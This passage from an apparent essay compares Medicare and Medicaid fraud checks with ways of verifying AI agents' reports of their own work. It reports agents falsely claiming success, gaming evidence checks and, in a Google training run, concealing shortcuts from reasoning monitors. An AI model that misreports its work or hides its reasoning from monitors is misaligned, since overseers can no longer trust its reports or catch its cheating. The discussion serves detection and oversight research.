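To test the ranking, Shekhar and colleagues searched Justice Department press releases about Medicare cases for the names of hospitals. About 1 in 12 hospitals appeared in them, compared with 21 of the 50 that the method ranked most suspicious. That is 4.9 times the rate from picking hospitals at random. An earlier version, *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection*, reported 8 times the random rate. The figure fell to 3 times when the researchers left out patients who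 had been in private Medicare plans, and to 1.4 times when they used only emergency cases, where patients have less choice of hospital.

The press releases are an imperfect test. They include cases from any year, and a match on a chain's name can mark several of its hospitals. A suspicious hospital that never appears in them may also have escaped prosecution. The Justice Department finds most of its hospital cases by means other than data analysis. Of 449 press releases naming hospitals in the study, 55 percent mention a whistleblower and 3 percent mention data. Even a modest gain from the ranking could therefore be useful if it leads investigators to hospitals that no insider has reported.

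Comparing hospitals can't reveal a fraud that all of them commit. Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that whistleblowers are more likely to expose such schemes because so many people would know about them.

### How a cheating provider can look normal

A provider who knows the limit can stay below it. A doctor who spends 30 hours a week on Medicare patients could bill for 69 more hours she didn't work and still be under 100. If the limit applied to her yearly average, she could bill 500 hours a week for ten weeks, then stop, and still be under it. Doctors had no reason to stay below 100 hours before Fang and Gong published their paper, but they would if a payer enforced that limit. GAO reports a growing number of "bust-out" schemes, in which a provider suddenly submits a huge volume of claims and tries to collect the money before anyone reacts. Since 2023, CMS and some of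 its contractors have run their models earlier in claims processing to catch these spikes before payment.

Fraudsters can also avoid attention by spreading claims over several identities. One Florida man with a felony conviction secretly owned five equipment suppliers and paid other people to pose as their owners. Contractors have found several non-operating hospices enrolled at one address under different suite numbers. A doctor can also divide impossible hours among insurers, each of which sees only its own share. When a partnership of public and private insurers pooled its members' claims, it found providers who had billed for more services than they could reasonably provide in one day.

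Fraud is hardest to find when the cheat's billing looks like everyone else's. A hospital that upcodes a few more patients under each of many common codes stands out less than one that overuses a single expensive code. Fraudsters also change the services they bill for once investigators catch on, and GAO's sources described schemes moving from one part of the country to another. Billing limits and comparisons with other providers still restrict how much a careful cheat can take, because billing like everyone else leaves less room for profit.

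### Why most flags can be wrong

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when what it looks for is rare. Suppose a company has 10,000 completion reports from AI agents, and 2 percent of them are overclaims. Its detector flags 80 percent of the overclaims and wrongly flags 5 percent of the accurate reports. The detector will flag 160 of the 200 overclaims and 490 of the 9,800 accurate reports, so the share of flags that are correct is:

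160 / (160 + 490) = 24.6%

In general, if *b* is the share of reports that are overclaims (the base rate), *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is:

bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

The table applies the same detector to other base rates.

| Share of reports that are overclaims | Overclaims flagged | Accurate reports flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
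| 36% | 2,880 | 320 | 90% |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 64% |
| 2% | 160 | 490 | 25% |
| 0.1% | 8 | 500 | 2% |

The first row uses the rate of false claims in OverclaimBench. A company that tested its detector on runs like those would find that 9 in 10 flags were right, but a smaller share would be right on ordinary work.

Flags that are right a quarter of the time are still useful. A reviewer who checks the 650 flagged reports will find 160 overclaims, compared with about 13 in 650 reports picked at random. But refusing payment or penalising the agent on the basis of a flag alone would be a mistake three quarters of the time. For half the flags to be right at a base rate of 2 percent, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 5 to about 1.6 percent. The detector also misses 40 overclaims, which only a random check of the unflagged reports could reveal.

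### Agent reports that cannot be true

The hours test can also be applied to agents. If an agent reports running a 40-minute test suite, but its whole run lasted six minutes, the report is probably false. A user can similarly compare the reported work with the number of tool calls the agent made or files it opened.

The amount of text the model received is an especially useful measure because vendors usually meter it for billing. If a folder holds 900,000 words and the model received only 200,000, it can't have read the whole folder. This check is cruder than looking in the log to see which files the agent opened, but it needs only one number from the bill.

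Matsumoto's correction shows why anyone who writes such rules has to know what the software counts before flagging a report as impossible. Some test programs save earlier results and rerun only the tests that a change could affect, so an agent can truthfully report 200 passes after two seconds. One command can open 50 files, so a run with ten tool calls might include a complete review. An agent that delegates to subagents can finish in ten minutes what would take a single agent two hours.

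Subagents can also make impossible work look plausible. If the software keeps a separate record for each of 12 subagents, each record may show a reasonable amount of work even when the main agent reports far more than all 12 did together. The company needs to pool the records, as the insurers did with their claims.

Such rules catch only gross overclaims. The OverclaimBench agent that opened one of 240 proofs would fail almost any of these rules, but the one that opened 175 of 221 files might well pass. Comparing agents with their peers can also miss overclaims, because the peers may be copies of the same model. If all the copies skip the last part of a long review, none of them will look unusual.

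### Simple text classifiers and AI judges

In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) tested whether software can recognise false reports from patterns in an agent's run. Advani calls a run a "false success" if the agent reports finishing the task but the end state shows that it did not.

The first dataset consists of 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations by agents from eight model families. A program checked the final state of the database and found that 1,730 runs had failed. Advani then used lists of phrases to sort the agents' closing messages from the failed runs. Phrases such as "successfully" counted towards false success, and phrases such as "I cannot" towards honest failure. This gave 616 false successes, 753 honest failures and 361 unclear cases. People who checked 200 of the labels agreed with 91.5 percent of them.

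False successes made up 45 percent of failures in airline tasks and 47 percent in retail tasks, but only 3 percent in telecom tasks. In telecom, the simulated customer could check the result independently. That may have kept the agents' reports accurate, but the tasks also differed in other ways, and there were only 15 telecom cases. Across models, the share ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which often argued in its written reasoning that an action must have worked instead of checking whether it had.

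The second dataset, AppWorld, covers tasks in personal apps such as email, payments and music. The agent records "success" or "fail" in a database, so Advani did not need to interpret its wording. Agents recorded "success" in 1,425 (75.8 percent) of the 1,879 failed runs that had a recorded status. These figures exclude two agent designs that always record success when they finish. The models were old, and included GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

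Advani's simple detectors count words and word pairs in a conversation, or use the sequence of requests an agent sends to the apps. They give more weight to terms that are rare in other runs, and learn from labelled examples which terms are associated with false success. Advani measures accuracy by AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen false success a higher score than a randomly chosen run of the other kind. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

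| Test | Customer service | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Simple detector, runs split at random | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Simple detector, model family not in training data | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Simple detector, tasks not in training data | 0.83 | 0.95 |
| Simple detector, airline to retail or the reverse | 0.67 | not applicable |
| Best AI judge | 0.64 | 0.54 |

The figures of 0.83 and 0.95 are the fairest estimates for new work, because the detector had not seen the tasks before. A neural network with 184 million parameters did no better than the simple detectors. The customer service column measures how well a detector tells false successes from real ones, which is what a user needs. The AppWorld data contain only failed runs, so that column measures how well it tells false successes from admitted failures. A user could do that by reading the status field, so the 0.95 is less useful than it looks.

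The detectors transferred well to new models but poorly to new types of work. A detector trained on airline conversations had learned words about airlines and scored only about 0.67 on retail conversations. With 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, a similar detector reached 0.79 to 0.83. A detector trained on conversations from 2024 scored 0.73 on newer conversations. A company would therefore have to label some of its own reports first and keep labelling more as its agents change.

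The AI judges did worse. Advani tried five models on the customer-service runs with several sets of instructions, and the best result was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's closing message removed. Providing the full task specification did not help. The judges tended to give higher ratings to confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them rated runs with phrases such as "has been processed" as 0.27 to 0.36 more complete than runs in which the agent admitted failure, whatever the outcome. In AppWorld, where there was no closing message, they seemed to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success. All five judges are well behind the best current models and saw only the transcript, so a newer judge that can inspect the database might do much better.

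Advani also reports what share of false successes each method would find if people reviewed only the most suspicious 10 percent of runs. The detector found 72 percent and the best judge 13 percent. This comparison is unfair to the judge, because the precision figures imply that about 45 percent of its test runs were false successes, compared with about 7 percent of the detector's. By flagging 10 percent of runs, even a perfect judge could have found only about 22 percent of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are, so the gap between the detector's 0.83 and the judge's 0.64 is better evidence that the simple detector is ahead.

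Half of the runs the detector flagged at that setting were false successes. If only 2 percent of runs were false successes, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 21 percent of flags would be correct, close to the 25 percent in the earlier example. The detector takes about a millisecond per run and the judge about four seconds, so a company could run the detector on every report and use slower checks only on those it flags.

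### When a false report reads like a true one

A text detector works only if false reports are worded differently from true ones. Advani reworded the closing messages of honest failures to sound confident, and both the detectors and the judges changed their verdicts in roughly 20 to 25 percent of cases. The test was preliminary, and the agents were not trying to avoid detection.

If false and true reports had the same wording, the detector would flag both at the same rate. In the example of 10,000 reports, it would catch 5 percent of the 200 overclaims, or 10, along with the same 490 accurate reports. Only 2 percent of its flags would be correct, no better than picking reports at random. This can happen without the agent intending it. If a developer penalises flagged reports during training, the model can improve its score by changing its wording instead of finishing the work. A developer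 that wants to keep using a detector should therefore keep the detector's scores out of training.

Records of actions are harder to imitate than wording. In AppWorld, runs in which the agent falsely reported success often contained many requests to read data but none to change it. If a user asks an agent to pay a friend and the log shows that it only looked at old payments, a report that it paid the friend is false, however well worded. The agent could still pass this check with a failed payment request or a payment to the wrong person, so the user also has to look for the payment itself.

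## Office-visit notes: what happens when payment depends on documentation

The main evidence of what happened during a visit to a doctor's office is the note the doctor writes afterwards. Medicare pays more for a demanding visit than for a simple one, and from the mid-1990s until 2020 the payment depended heavily on how much the note contained.

### How the guidelines graded a visit

Medicare has five levels of office visit for patients the practice has seen in the past three years. Guidelines that Medicare and the American Medical Association issued in 1995 and 1997 based the level on three components: the history (what the patient tells the doctor), the examination, and medical decision-making (how hard the problem is to diagnose and treat). For these patients, two of the three components had to reach the level billed, while new patients' visits had to reach it on all three.

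The difficulty of a decision is hard to judge, but anyone can count items in a history or an examination. The 1995 version counted the body areas and organ systems that the doctor examined. The 1997 version counted individual elements, such as feeling the thyroid or listening to the lungs. Doctors could use whichever version suited them. The table gives the 1997 requirements for a known patient at the two middle levels.

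| | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| History: details of the complaint | 1–3 | 4 or more |
| History: body systems asked about | 1 | 2–9 |
| History: past, family or social facts | None | 1 |
| Examination: elements | 6–11 | 12 or more |
| Decision-making | Low complexity | Moderate complexity |
| Medicare payment in 2020 | $76 | $110 |

Suppose a returning patient comes in with a sore throat. The doctor writes that the throat has hurt for three days, that the patient has no cough, and that six elements of the examination were normal. That note qualifies the visit for level 3. In a longer note, the doctor adds that the pain is severe and gets worse with swallowing, that the patient has no stomach pain and doesn't smoke, and that six more elements were normal. The history and the examination then both reach level 4. Two of the three components are enough to qualify for a level, so the visit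 pays $34 more, although the diagnosis and treatment are the same.

The longer note could describe a more thorough visit. It's also possible that the doctor asked and examined just as much in both visits but left half of it out of the short note. Or she could have clicked a button that filled in normal findings for an examination she never did. A reviewer who has only the notes can't tell which of these happened.

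Medicare's claims manual tried to prevent this by making medical necessity the overriding criterion and warning that the volume of documentation should not decide the level of service billed. But a reviewer can count twelve elements in a minute, while arguing that six were unnecessary takes clinical judgement and invites an appeal.

### Templates and copied text

Electronic records made long notes quick to write. A template can insert a full set of normal findings with one click, and a doctor can copy yesterday's note into today's. Wang, Khanna and Najafi (2017) traced the text of 23,630 hospital notes at the University of California, San Francisco. Doctors had typed 18 percent of the text and copied 46 percent, and the software had imported the rest from elsewhere in the record. At another academic medical centre, Rule and colleagues (2021) found that the median length of outpatient notes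 grew by 60 percent between 2009 and 2018.

Copied text may still be true, since a patient's allergies and past operations rarely change. To find out whether notes are true, somebody has to watch the visit. Berdahl and colleagues (2019) studied nine emergency doctors in training as they saw 180 patients. Observers and audio recordings confirmed only 38.5 percent of the body systems that the doctors had documented asking about, and 53.2 percent of those they had documented examining. The sample was small, and an observer can miss a quick glance at a patient's skin. Still, an auditor counting items in these notes would have given credit for all of them, including the unconfirmed ones.

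The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) had professional coders compare a random sample of 2010 claims for office visits and similar services with the medical records. In its 2014 report, it estimated that Medicare had paid $6.7 billion improperly, or 21 percent of its spending on these services. Doctors had billed too high a level on 26 percent of claims and too low a level on about 15 percent. Another 19 percent lacked documentation, which is the main source of improper payments in Medicare's annual sample. The coders had only the notes, so a note describing an examination that never happened would have counted as support for the claim.

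HHS OIG also found that only about a quarter of hospitals had a policy on copying and pasting. Few of Medicare's contractors reviewed electronic records any differently from paper ones, and some could not tell whether a doctor had copied a passage. Electronic record systems keep audit logs of who entered what and when, but few contractors used these logs.

### The 2021 reform

Since January 2021, the history and examination have not counted towards the level of an office visit. The doctor bills either by the complexity of the decision-making or by her total time on the patient that day. Level 3 requires 20 minutes and level 4 requires 30. The sore throat is now a level 3 visit whichever note the doctor writes, unless she spends half an hour on it.

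This removed the reward for padding an examination, but complexity still depends partly on how many problems the doctor addresses and how many tests she orders or reviews. The doctor also reports her own time, so rounding 27 minutes up to 30 can now raise the price as much as six extra examination elements once did.

Apathy and colleagues (2022) studied more than 300,000 clinicians before and after the change. Billing moved towards higher levels, but the length of notes and the time clinicians spent in the record barely changed. The shift in billing could be what the reform was meant to produce, because a visit with a lot of thinking and little examining can now be billed at a higher level. The long notes probably survived because keeping a template takes no effort, much as hospitals had little reason to remove their admission software when the audits slowed.

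### AI scribes and higher billing

An AI scribe is a program that listens to a visit, drafts the note and often suggests billing codes. Billing tends to rise when doctors adopt one, but estimates of the rise vary a good deal.

At six big health systems that introduced AI scribes, visits by both new and established patients shifted to higher billing levels between 2018 and 2024, according to Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing Warrants Examination*. Skila AI, a news site, puts the shift at 12 to 20 percentage points, with high-level visits rising from 60.5 to 80.0 percent of new-patient visits at one system. AI scribes probably explain only part of the rise, because they became common only towards the end of this period and the 2021 reform came in the middle of it.

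Shorter comparisons show smaller effects. Nabla's *What better documentation reveals about E/M coding* describes an eight-week pilot of the company's scribe at University of Toledo Health. Level 4 visits rose from 41 to 45 percent of established-patient visits, and level 5 visits from 3 to 5 percent, even though the pilot included no coding software. If the additional level 4 and 5 visits would all otherwise have been level 3, the change would add an average of about $2.80 per established-patient visit at 2020 Medicare rates. Nabla sells the scribe, and vendors are likely to publicise pilots that went well.

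*Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) studied doctors at UCSF. Those who used a scribe brought in roughly $3,000 more a year, according to Advisory Board (2026). At $34 per visit, that equals moving about 90 visits a year up one billing level, or fewer than two a week. The doctors had volunteered to try the scribe early, and UCSF says it is unclear whether the money came from more services or from different coding. A study of over 8,500 doctors at five academic medical centres found a small increase in weekly visits, according to mHealth Spot's *AI scribes boost doctor income by at least $167 per month*, so some of the extra income probably came from seeing more patients.

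Small amounts per visit can add up. Medwave (2026), a billing company, cites one study that found about $22 million in extra spending on maternity claims and another that projected up to $2.3 billion in added costs across the industry. However, GAO's *AI for Medical Notes and Coding* (2026) calls the overall effect on health spending uncertain.

### Recovered work or inflated codes?

Allison Oakes, Trilliant's chief research officer, thinks the increase probably reflects work that doctors used to leave unbilled. In TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*, she suggests that they billed too low because of incomplete notes, poor coding or fear of the False Claims Act. Healthcare Brew's *The benefits and hidden costs of AI scribes* explains that notes can be incomplete because doctors often finish them long after the appointment and forget some of the discussion.

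The inspector general's review partly supports this, since about 15 percent of the 2010 claims were billed too low. But 26 percent were billed too high, and a scribe that only made billing more accurate should have corrected those too. If the errors were still in those proportions, accurate notes would not raise the average level. This is a reason to doubt that accuracy explains the whole rise, though it isn't proof, because the 2010 figures predate the reform.

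The other reading is that scribes inflate the codes. Advisory Board notes that scribes often suggest codes a doctor might not have included. Caroline Pearson, who heads the Peterson Health Technology Institute, told Advisory Board that investors, insurers and providers all privately agree that scribes are "increasing coding intensity". They agree that the levels are rising, but this doesn't establish whether the care given in the visits justifies the higher levels.

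Suppose a patient being treated for high blood pressure mentions a sore knee on the way out, and the scribe adds a sentence to the note listing the knee as a second problem. The doctor did hear about the knee, but under the 2021 rules a problem counts only if she addressed it. If she only nodded, the scribe could record the knee as either addressed or merely mentioned.

Recordings could help show whether scribes capture work that doctors did but would otherwise not have billed. Coders could grade a sample of visits from the recordings alone, without knowing which doctors used a scribe, and compare their grades with the bills. If scribes do capture this work, bills should match the coders' grades when a doctor uses a scribe and fall below them when she doesn't. Oakes also points out that scribes provide reliable timestamps for the length of a visit, though these don't cover work the doctor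 does after the patient leaves.

In October 2025, Cigna began cutting many level 4 and 5 claims by one level unless the documentation clearly supports the higher one, according to a policy brief by Dai, Kvedar and Polsky summarised in HCC Buddy's *Coding intensity is climbing where AI documentation landed*. The obvious way to get such a claim paid in full is to send a more complete note, which is what an AI scribe produces.

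### A market for documents

Tying payment to documentation gives the payer a way to check claims. Without notes, HHS OIG's coders would have had nothing to review. But once a document is worth money, people will find cheaper ways to produce it, and others will sell them the tools. AI scribe sales reached $600 million in a single year, according to mHealth Spot.

The cheaper a document becomes, the less it proves. Suppose half of all patients with a sore throat get a full examination, and doctors who do one write it up 90 percent of the time. If doctors who skip it write one up only 10 percent of the time, because inventing findings by hand is tedious, then a note with a full examination is true with probability:

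(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

Now suppose a template fills in the findings, so that doctors write up 95 percent of the examinations they do and 80 percent of those they skip. The same note is true with probability:

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 54%

The note looks the same or better, but it now tells a reviewer almost nothing beyond the 50 percent she started with.

AI agents begin at this second stage, because a language model can write a detailed account of work in seconds whether or not it did the work. A company that asked its agents for longer reports, or for a paragraph of evidence under every statement, would repeat the mistake of the 1997 guidelines.

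### Tying each statement to a logged action

Several proposals from 2026 link the statements in an agent's report to the records of what it did. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that runs beside a coding agent and copies its messages, tool calls and results. Another model then groups these records into steps and adds links such as "supports" and "checked by". A user can pick a statement in the report and follow the links to the original records.

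In one example, an agent added a function to a library for analysing networks. The first version passed its tests. The agent then looked at how similar functions handle missing points, added a safeguard with its own test, and ran the tests again. Its final status reported one passing run, but the ledger listed the two runs separately, so a reader could see which behaviour each had covered.

Kim and colleagues give two worked examples but don't measure how often the links are right. A model infers the links, so a link can be wrong even when the underlying records are accurate. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the ledger as an aid to an auditor and keep the original records in view.

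*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) leaves less to a model's judgement. Each claim must cite a particular tool call, event or final value. Software checks whether the agent made the call, the order of events, and the final value in the database. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model call receives only the claim and the cited record, not the argument that led to the claim.

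Other designs don't count an agent's own statements as evidence. In *StructureClaw* (2026), which covers structural engineering, a written report cannot prove that an analysis took place, and every numerical claim needs a result in the record. The agent in *LedgerAgent* (2026) keeps a list of facts that it can update only by successfully reading them from the outside system, so after changing something it has to read the new value back. That should help with agents that assume an action worked, which Advani saw in many of the false successes.

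### Does a ledger make agents check more?

Ko, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Enough Not Enough?*, tested a ledger on agents that search the web. They collected 215 questions whose answers must meet at least three conditions, such as which singer fits several descriptions. For each candidate answer and condition, an evaluator model recorded in the ledger whether the search results supported the claim that the candidate met the condition, and whether the agent believed that it did. An answer was "underverified" if at least one condition lacked support in the search results. People who checked the evaluator's verdicts found them 93 percent accurate.

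The most accurate agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, answered 56.7 percent of the questions correctly, but 52.1 percent of its answers were underverified. Nineteen percent of its answers were correct but lacked full support. An underverified answer is therefore not the same as an overclaim, though a user would be wrong to assume that the agent checked everything.

Ko and colleagues then showed agents the evidence half of the ledger, updated after every step, as they worked. The table compares the agents' results with and without it. ReAct, used here with a larger or a smaller model, is a simple design in which the model alternates between reasoning and searching.

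| Agent | Correct, no ledger | Correct, with ledger | Underverified, no ledger | Underverified, with ledger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, larger model | 39.1% | 50.7% | 76.3% | 49.8% |
| ReAct, smaller model | 36.3% | 41.4% | 62.8% | 57.7% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 56.7% | 58.9% | 52.1% | 51.4% |

The ledger helped the larger ReAct agent a great deal, but it reduced Tongyi DeepResearch's underverified answers by only one or two out of 215 questions. Much of the larger ReAct agent's gain may have come from extra checking of any kind. When Ko and colleagues simply forced it to keep searching, its underverified answers fell to 52.9 percent, but it took about 70 steps per question instead of 42, and its accuracy rose only to 41.3 percent.

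A smaller model kept the ledger for the other two agents. Although the ledger showed these agents which conditions were still open, it led them to claim more often that a condition was met when the search results didn't show it. The rate of such claims rose by 7.9 percentage points for Tongyi DeepResearch and 5.6 for the smaller ReAct agent.

### Google's accidental penalty

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalised shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without properly doing the task, and accidentally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning as well.

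Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26 percent more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

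If the 26 percent rise applies to the number of shortcuts, every 100 at the start would become 126 at the end. Shortcuts the model took silently would rise from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would fall only from 89 to 80. A developer who tracked only the words would have seen a 61 percent improvement even though the model was cheating more.

The run was small and not part of any production model. But in a comparable Google run where the scoring no longer included the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause.

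Google could detect the shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention only because it also examined the solutions. Like a doctor's note, the reasoning is informative until someone rewards or penalizes its wording.

### What an agent writes and what its actions leave behind

The same distinction applies to every kind of evidence in a completion report. Some of it is text the agent wrote, and some is a by-product of the work.

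| Statement in the report | Evidence the agent writes | Evidence its actions leave |
|---|---|---|
| "All 200 tests pass" | A summary of the results | The test command and its output in the execution log |
| "I read all 240 proofs" | A remark about each proof | The text that the software sent to the model |
| "I paid your friend" | A confirmation message | The payment in the account |
| "A manager approved this email" | An entry naming the manager | The approval on a separate server |

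*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) works through a case like the last row, a company's claim that a person approves every external email. The agent's settings require approval, but they can't prove the claim because they don't record which emails went out. For one email, the agent's own log names an approval. The server that issues approvals recorded a person granting it for the same recipient and content, and four seconds later the mail gateway recorded the delivery. The agent wrote neither of those records. To prove the claim for a whole month, an auditor would have to match every delivery in the gateway's log in the same way. (Records kept by an outside party are a subject of their own.)

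Agents can also learn to produce evidence from actions without doing the work it is meant to show. OverclaimBench counts a file as touched if the agent has read at least one line of it. This test works as a measurement, but if a developer rewarded it in training, an agent could earn full marks with one command that prints the opening lines of all 240 proofs. The log would be genuine, but the agent would not have meaningfully reviewed the proofs, just as a doctor can complete a templated examination note without meaningfully examining the patient.

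The strength of evidence depends on how much effort it takes to produce without doing the work. Printing a few lines from each proof takes far less effort than checking the proofs. Making a web shop charge the right total for discount codes that the agent has never seen is about as hard as fixing the fault. Tests that the agent wrote itself fall in between.

*Bounded Loops* (2026) therefore uses a check that the agent cannot edit, instead of the agent's own judgment, to determine whether a job is finished. The company still has to measure how often that check accepts unfinished work.

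## Home-care visits: independent records that a service took place

Medicaid, the US health program for people with low incomes, pays attendants to help disabled and older people at home with tasks such as bathing, dressing and eating. A dishonest attendant can invent these visits fairly easily because, unlike a hospital stay with staff and other patients around, a home visit may leave no evidence except a timesheet. In Newsday's *DiNapoli's audit questions billions of dollars in NY's home health care program*, Bill Hammond of the Empire Center, a New York think tank, points out that no manager is there to see whether the attendant turned up. Often the only witness is the patient, who may have dementia or depend on the attendant. Hammond adds that patients are less likely to complain when the paid carer is a relative.

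Two of the four states in GAO's *Medicaid Personal Care Services* relied on the patient's signature on the attendant's paper timesheet. But a patient can sign without checking the hours, and a dishonest attendant can forge the signature.

Personal care accounted for 12 percent of the fraud cases that state Medicaid fraud units investigated in fiscal year 2015, according to *Electronic Visit Verification for Personal Care Services* (2019), a brief by MACPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicaid. Between 2012 and 2015, indictments of attendants and their employers rose 56 percent and convictions rose 33 percent, while spending on personal care rose 22 percent. Fraud may have grown faster than spending, or prosecutors may have focused on it more.

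### Six facts about each visit

The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 requires states to use electronic visit verification (EVV) for home visits that Medicaid pays for. An EVV system records the type of service, who received it, who provided it, the date, the location, and the times it began and ended. The deadlines were January 2020 for personal care and January 2023 for home health care, and states that miss them face a cut of up to 1 percent in their federal matching rate.

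The Congressional Budget Office expected EVV to save $290 million over ten years (Miller, Breslin and Chapman, 2021, *Impact of Electronic Visit Verification (EVV) on Personal Care Services Workers*). That is a modest average of $29 million a year, about 0.2 percent of what Medicaid spent on personal care in 2015.

HHS OIG's *Colorado Could Improve Its Electronic Visit Verification System* (2026) explains how one state's system works. On arrival, the attendant opens a phone app, selects the patient and the service, and starts the visit. The app records the phone's GPS position. An attendant without the app can call in, and the system recognises the phone's number. At the end of the visit, the attendant checks out the same way. If the phone is broken or the attendant forgets to check out, the employer can type in the details later, which is called a manual entry.

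The employer submits its claim separately. Before paying, the state looks for a visit record with the same provider, patient, type of service and date, and denies the claim if it finds none. This check doesn't compare locations or times, so a claim for four hours could pass it when the visit lasted only half an hour.

### Manual entries in Colorado

HHS OIG drew a random sample of 160 claim lines, each covering one or more visits, from the 1.3 million that Colorado paid in the year to June 2024. It found at least one problem with the visit records for 91 of the sampled lines.

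| Problem | Claim lines, out of 160 |
|---|---|
| Employer entered at least one visit manually | 62 |
| At least one visit was missing from the system | 17 |
| Record gave no location | 16 |
| GPS mismatch with the patient's home that nobody resolved | 16 |

After weighting the sample, HHS OIG estimated that 52 percent of all the claim lines had such problems, with a 90 percent confidence interval of about 45 to 60 percent.

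Colorado officials agreed that manual entries should be exceptions, but the system set no limit on them. All 185 of one patient's visit records for a year were manual. For all 58 visits on one claim line, the employer had chosen the explanation that staff forgot to clock in or out. When a claim covered several dates, the payment system also did not look for a visit record for each date. One claim line covered 29 dates, only 6 of which had a recorded visit.

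Automatic records can be wrong too. GPS records showed one attendant at a patient's home on five consecutive days, but a different attendant signed the timesheets. The employer explained that the first attendant had car trouble and the second had filled in. If so, somebody probably used the absent attendant's login. GPS shows where a phone is, but not who is holding it. Colorado's data warehouse automatically entered the patient's address for some visits that attendants phoned in or employers typed in. An attendant could call from her own home on an approved phone, and the data would still show her at the patient's home.

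None of this establishes that a visit was a phantom service. The $8.0 million refund that HHS OIG requested from Colorado was for other errors, such as missing background checks and excessive rates. Colorado disputed most of the findings and argued that a GPS reading satisfies the location requirement even when taken away from the patient's home, since attendants may accompany patients to a doctor or to church. This is fair, because a reading taken at a clinic is better evidence than an address that someone types in later. But a reading can't expose a false visit unless someone compares it with where the visit should have taken place.

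CMS encouraged Maine to review providers that had manually entered or adjusted an unusually high number of visits, according to slides from the Michigan HomeCare & Hospice Association (2026).

### Unverified visits in New York and Ohio

New York paid $14.5 billion for 82 million personal care services that had no matching visit record, according to a 2024 state comptroller audit summarised in *Electronic Visit Verification (EVV)* (Kaiser, 2025). The state's software had a feature that could have flagged such problems, but the health department had not turned it on. Providers could also adjust records before submitting them, without giving a reason or telling the department.

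Newsday lists claims that the state paid, including one of $207 for a single second of service. In another case, two carers reported shifts of 15 and 16 hours with the same patient on the same day, and the shifts overlapped by 13.5 hours.

The health department replied that some findings reflected mismatched data and did not necessarily mean the claims were wrong. The audit also found $9.7 million in payments for home care while the patient was in hospital. That is less than a tenth of 1 percent of the $14.5 billion, but it is much stronger evidence because the hospital's records contradict the claims, whereas a missing record only leaves a claim unsupported. The two figures are so far apart that they do little to narrow estimates of phantom visits.

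The Ohio Auditor of State found that about $1.1 billion of $2 billion in payments for home visits in 2022 had no matching record. Of 100 providers in the auditors' sample, 37 had submitted no visit data. Ohio did not require EVV that year, and the auditors recommended making it a condition of payment. Hammond thinks New York had the same problem, because everyone knew the state was not using the records.

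New York has since tightened its rules. The state told CMS in a letter that it now requires EVV for all services that involve home visits, and that its health department and Medicaid inspector general both use the data (New York State, 2026).

### Objections from disabled people and carers

Miller and colleagues interviewed 12 patients and 8 attendants in Ohio, Illinois and Texas, three states that adopted electronic visit verification (EVV) early. Some attendants had to finish checking in before they could help a patient who urgently needed the toilet. Others received late or inaccurate pay because the system had recorded the wrong times. Some systems only accepted check-ins from approved places, which restricted where patients could go. Miller and colleagues also note that voice verification may not recognise patients with speech disorders. The sample was too small to show how common these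 problems are.

Some interviewees also saw benefits. They thought EVV encouraged attendants to arrive on time, especially for older patients with cognitive limitations who could not easily monitor them. When EVV worked, its records were more accurate than paper timesheets.

A system that tracks attendants also tracks the people they look after. For *Electronic Visit Verification*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, Mateescu interviewed twenty workers and patients, as well as advocates, and found that the monitoring had a chilling effect on disabled and older people's daily lives. OnLabor's *Electronic Visit Verification Surveils Homecare Workers and Clients* contrasts EVV with audits of billing practices, which examine the companies instead of the workers and clients.

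Some of this tracking is unnecessary. An app needs the location only at check-in and check-out, according to a presentation published by ADvancing States, an association of state agencies for older and disabled people. Strictly limiting manual entries would make phantom visits harder to hide, but it would also delay pay for honest attendants whose phones had failed. Reviewing the employers that use manual entries most often is a better compromise.

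### The patient as a witness

Patients can tell a payer whether a visit took place. Traditional Medicare sends patients summaries of the services that providers have billed in their names, and patients can report anything they don't recognise. According to MedPAC, the Senior Medicare Patrol's 54 federally funded projects train older adults and others to spot and report fraud.

Patients are most useful for catching claims for services that never took place. Someone who lives alone and has a good memory will know that nobody visited on Tuesday. But the check depends on patients reading the summary, remembering the date and being willing to complain. A patient whose attendant is her nephew may not want to report him.

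Patients are much less useful for checking claims when a service did take place but was not what the provider billed for. MedPAC describes a Michigan oncologist who gave chemotherapy to people who did not have cancer, and those patients could have confirmed every treatment on their summaries. In Maryland, an X-ray company had an unqualified person interpret nursing home patients' images and billed under the names of doctors who had not been involved. Two patients died after missed diagnoses. The patients saw someone take their X-rays but had no way of knowing who read them.

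### Execution logs as visit records

An AI agent's execution log resembles an EVV record and can hold equivalents of all six facts.

| Visit record | Execution log |
|---|---|
| Type of service | The tool call, such as a command to run tests |
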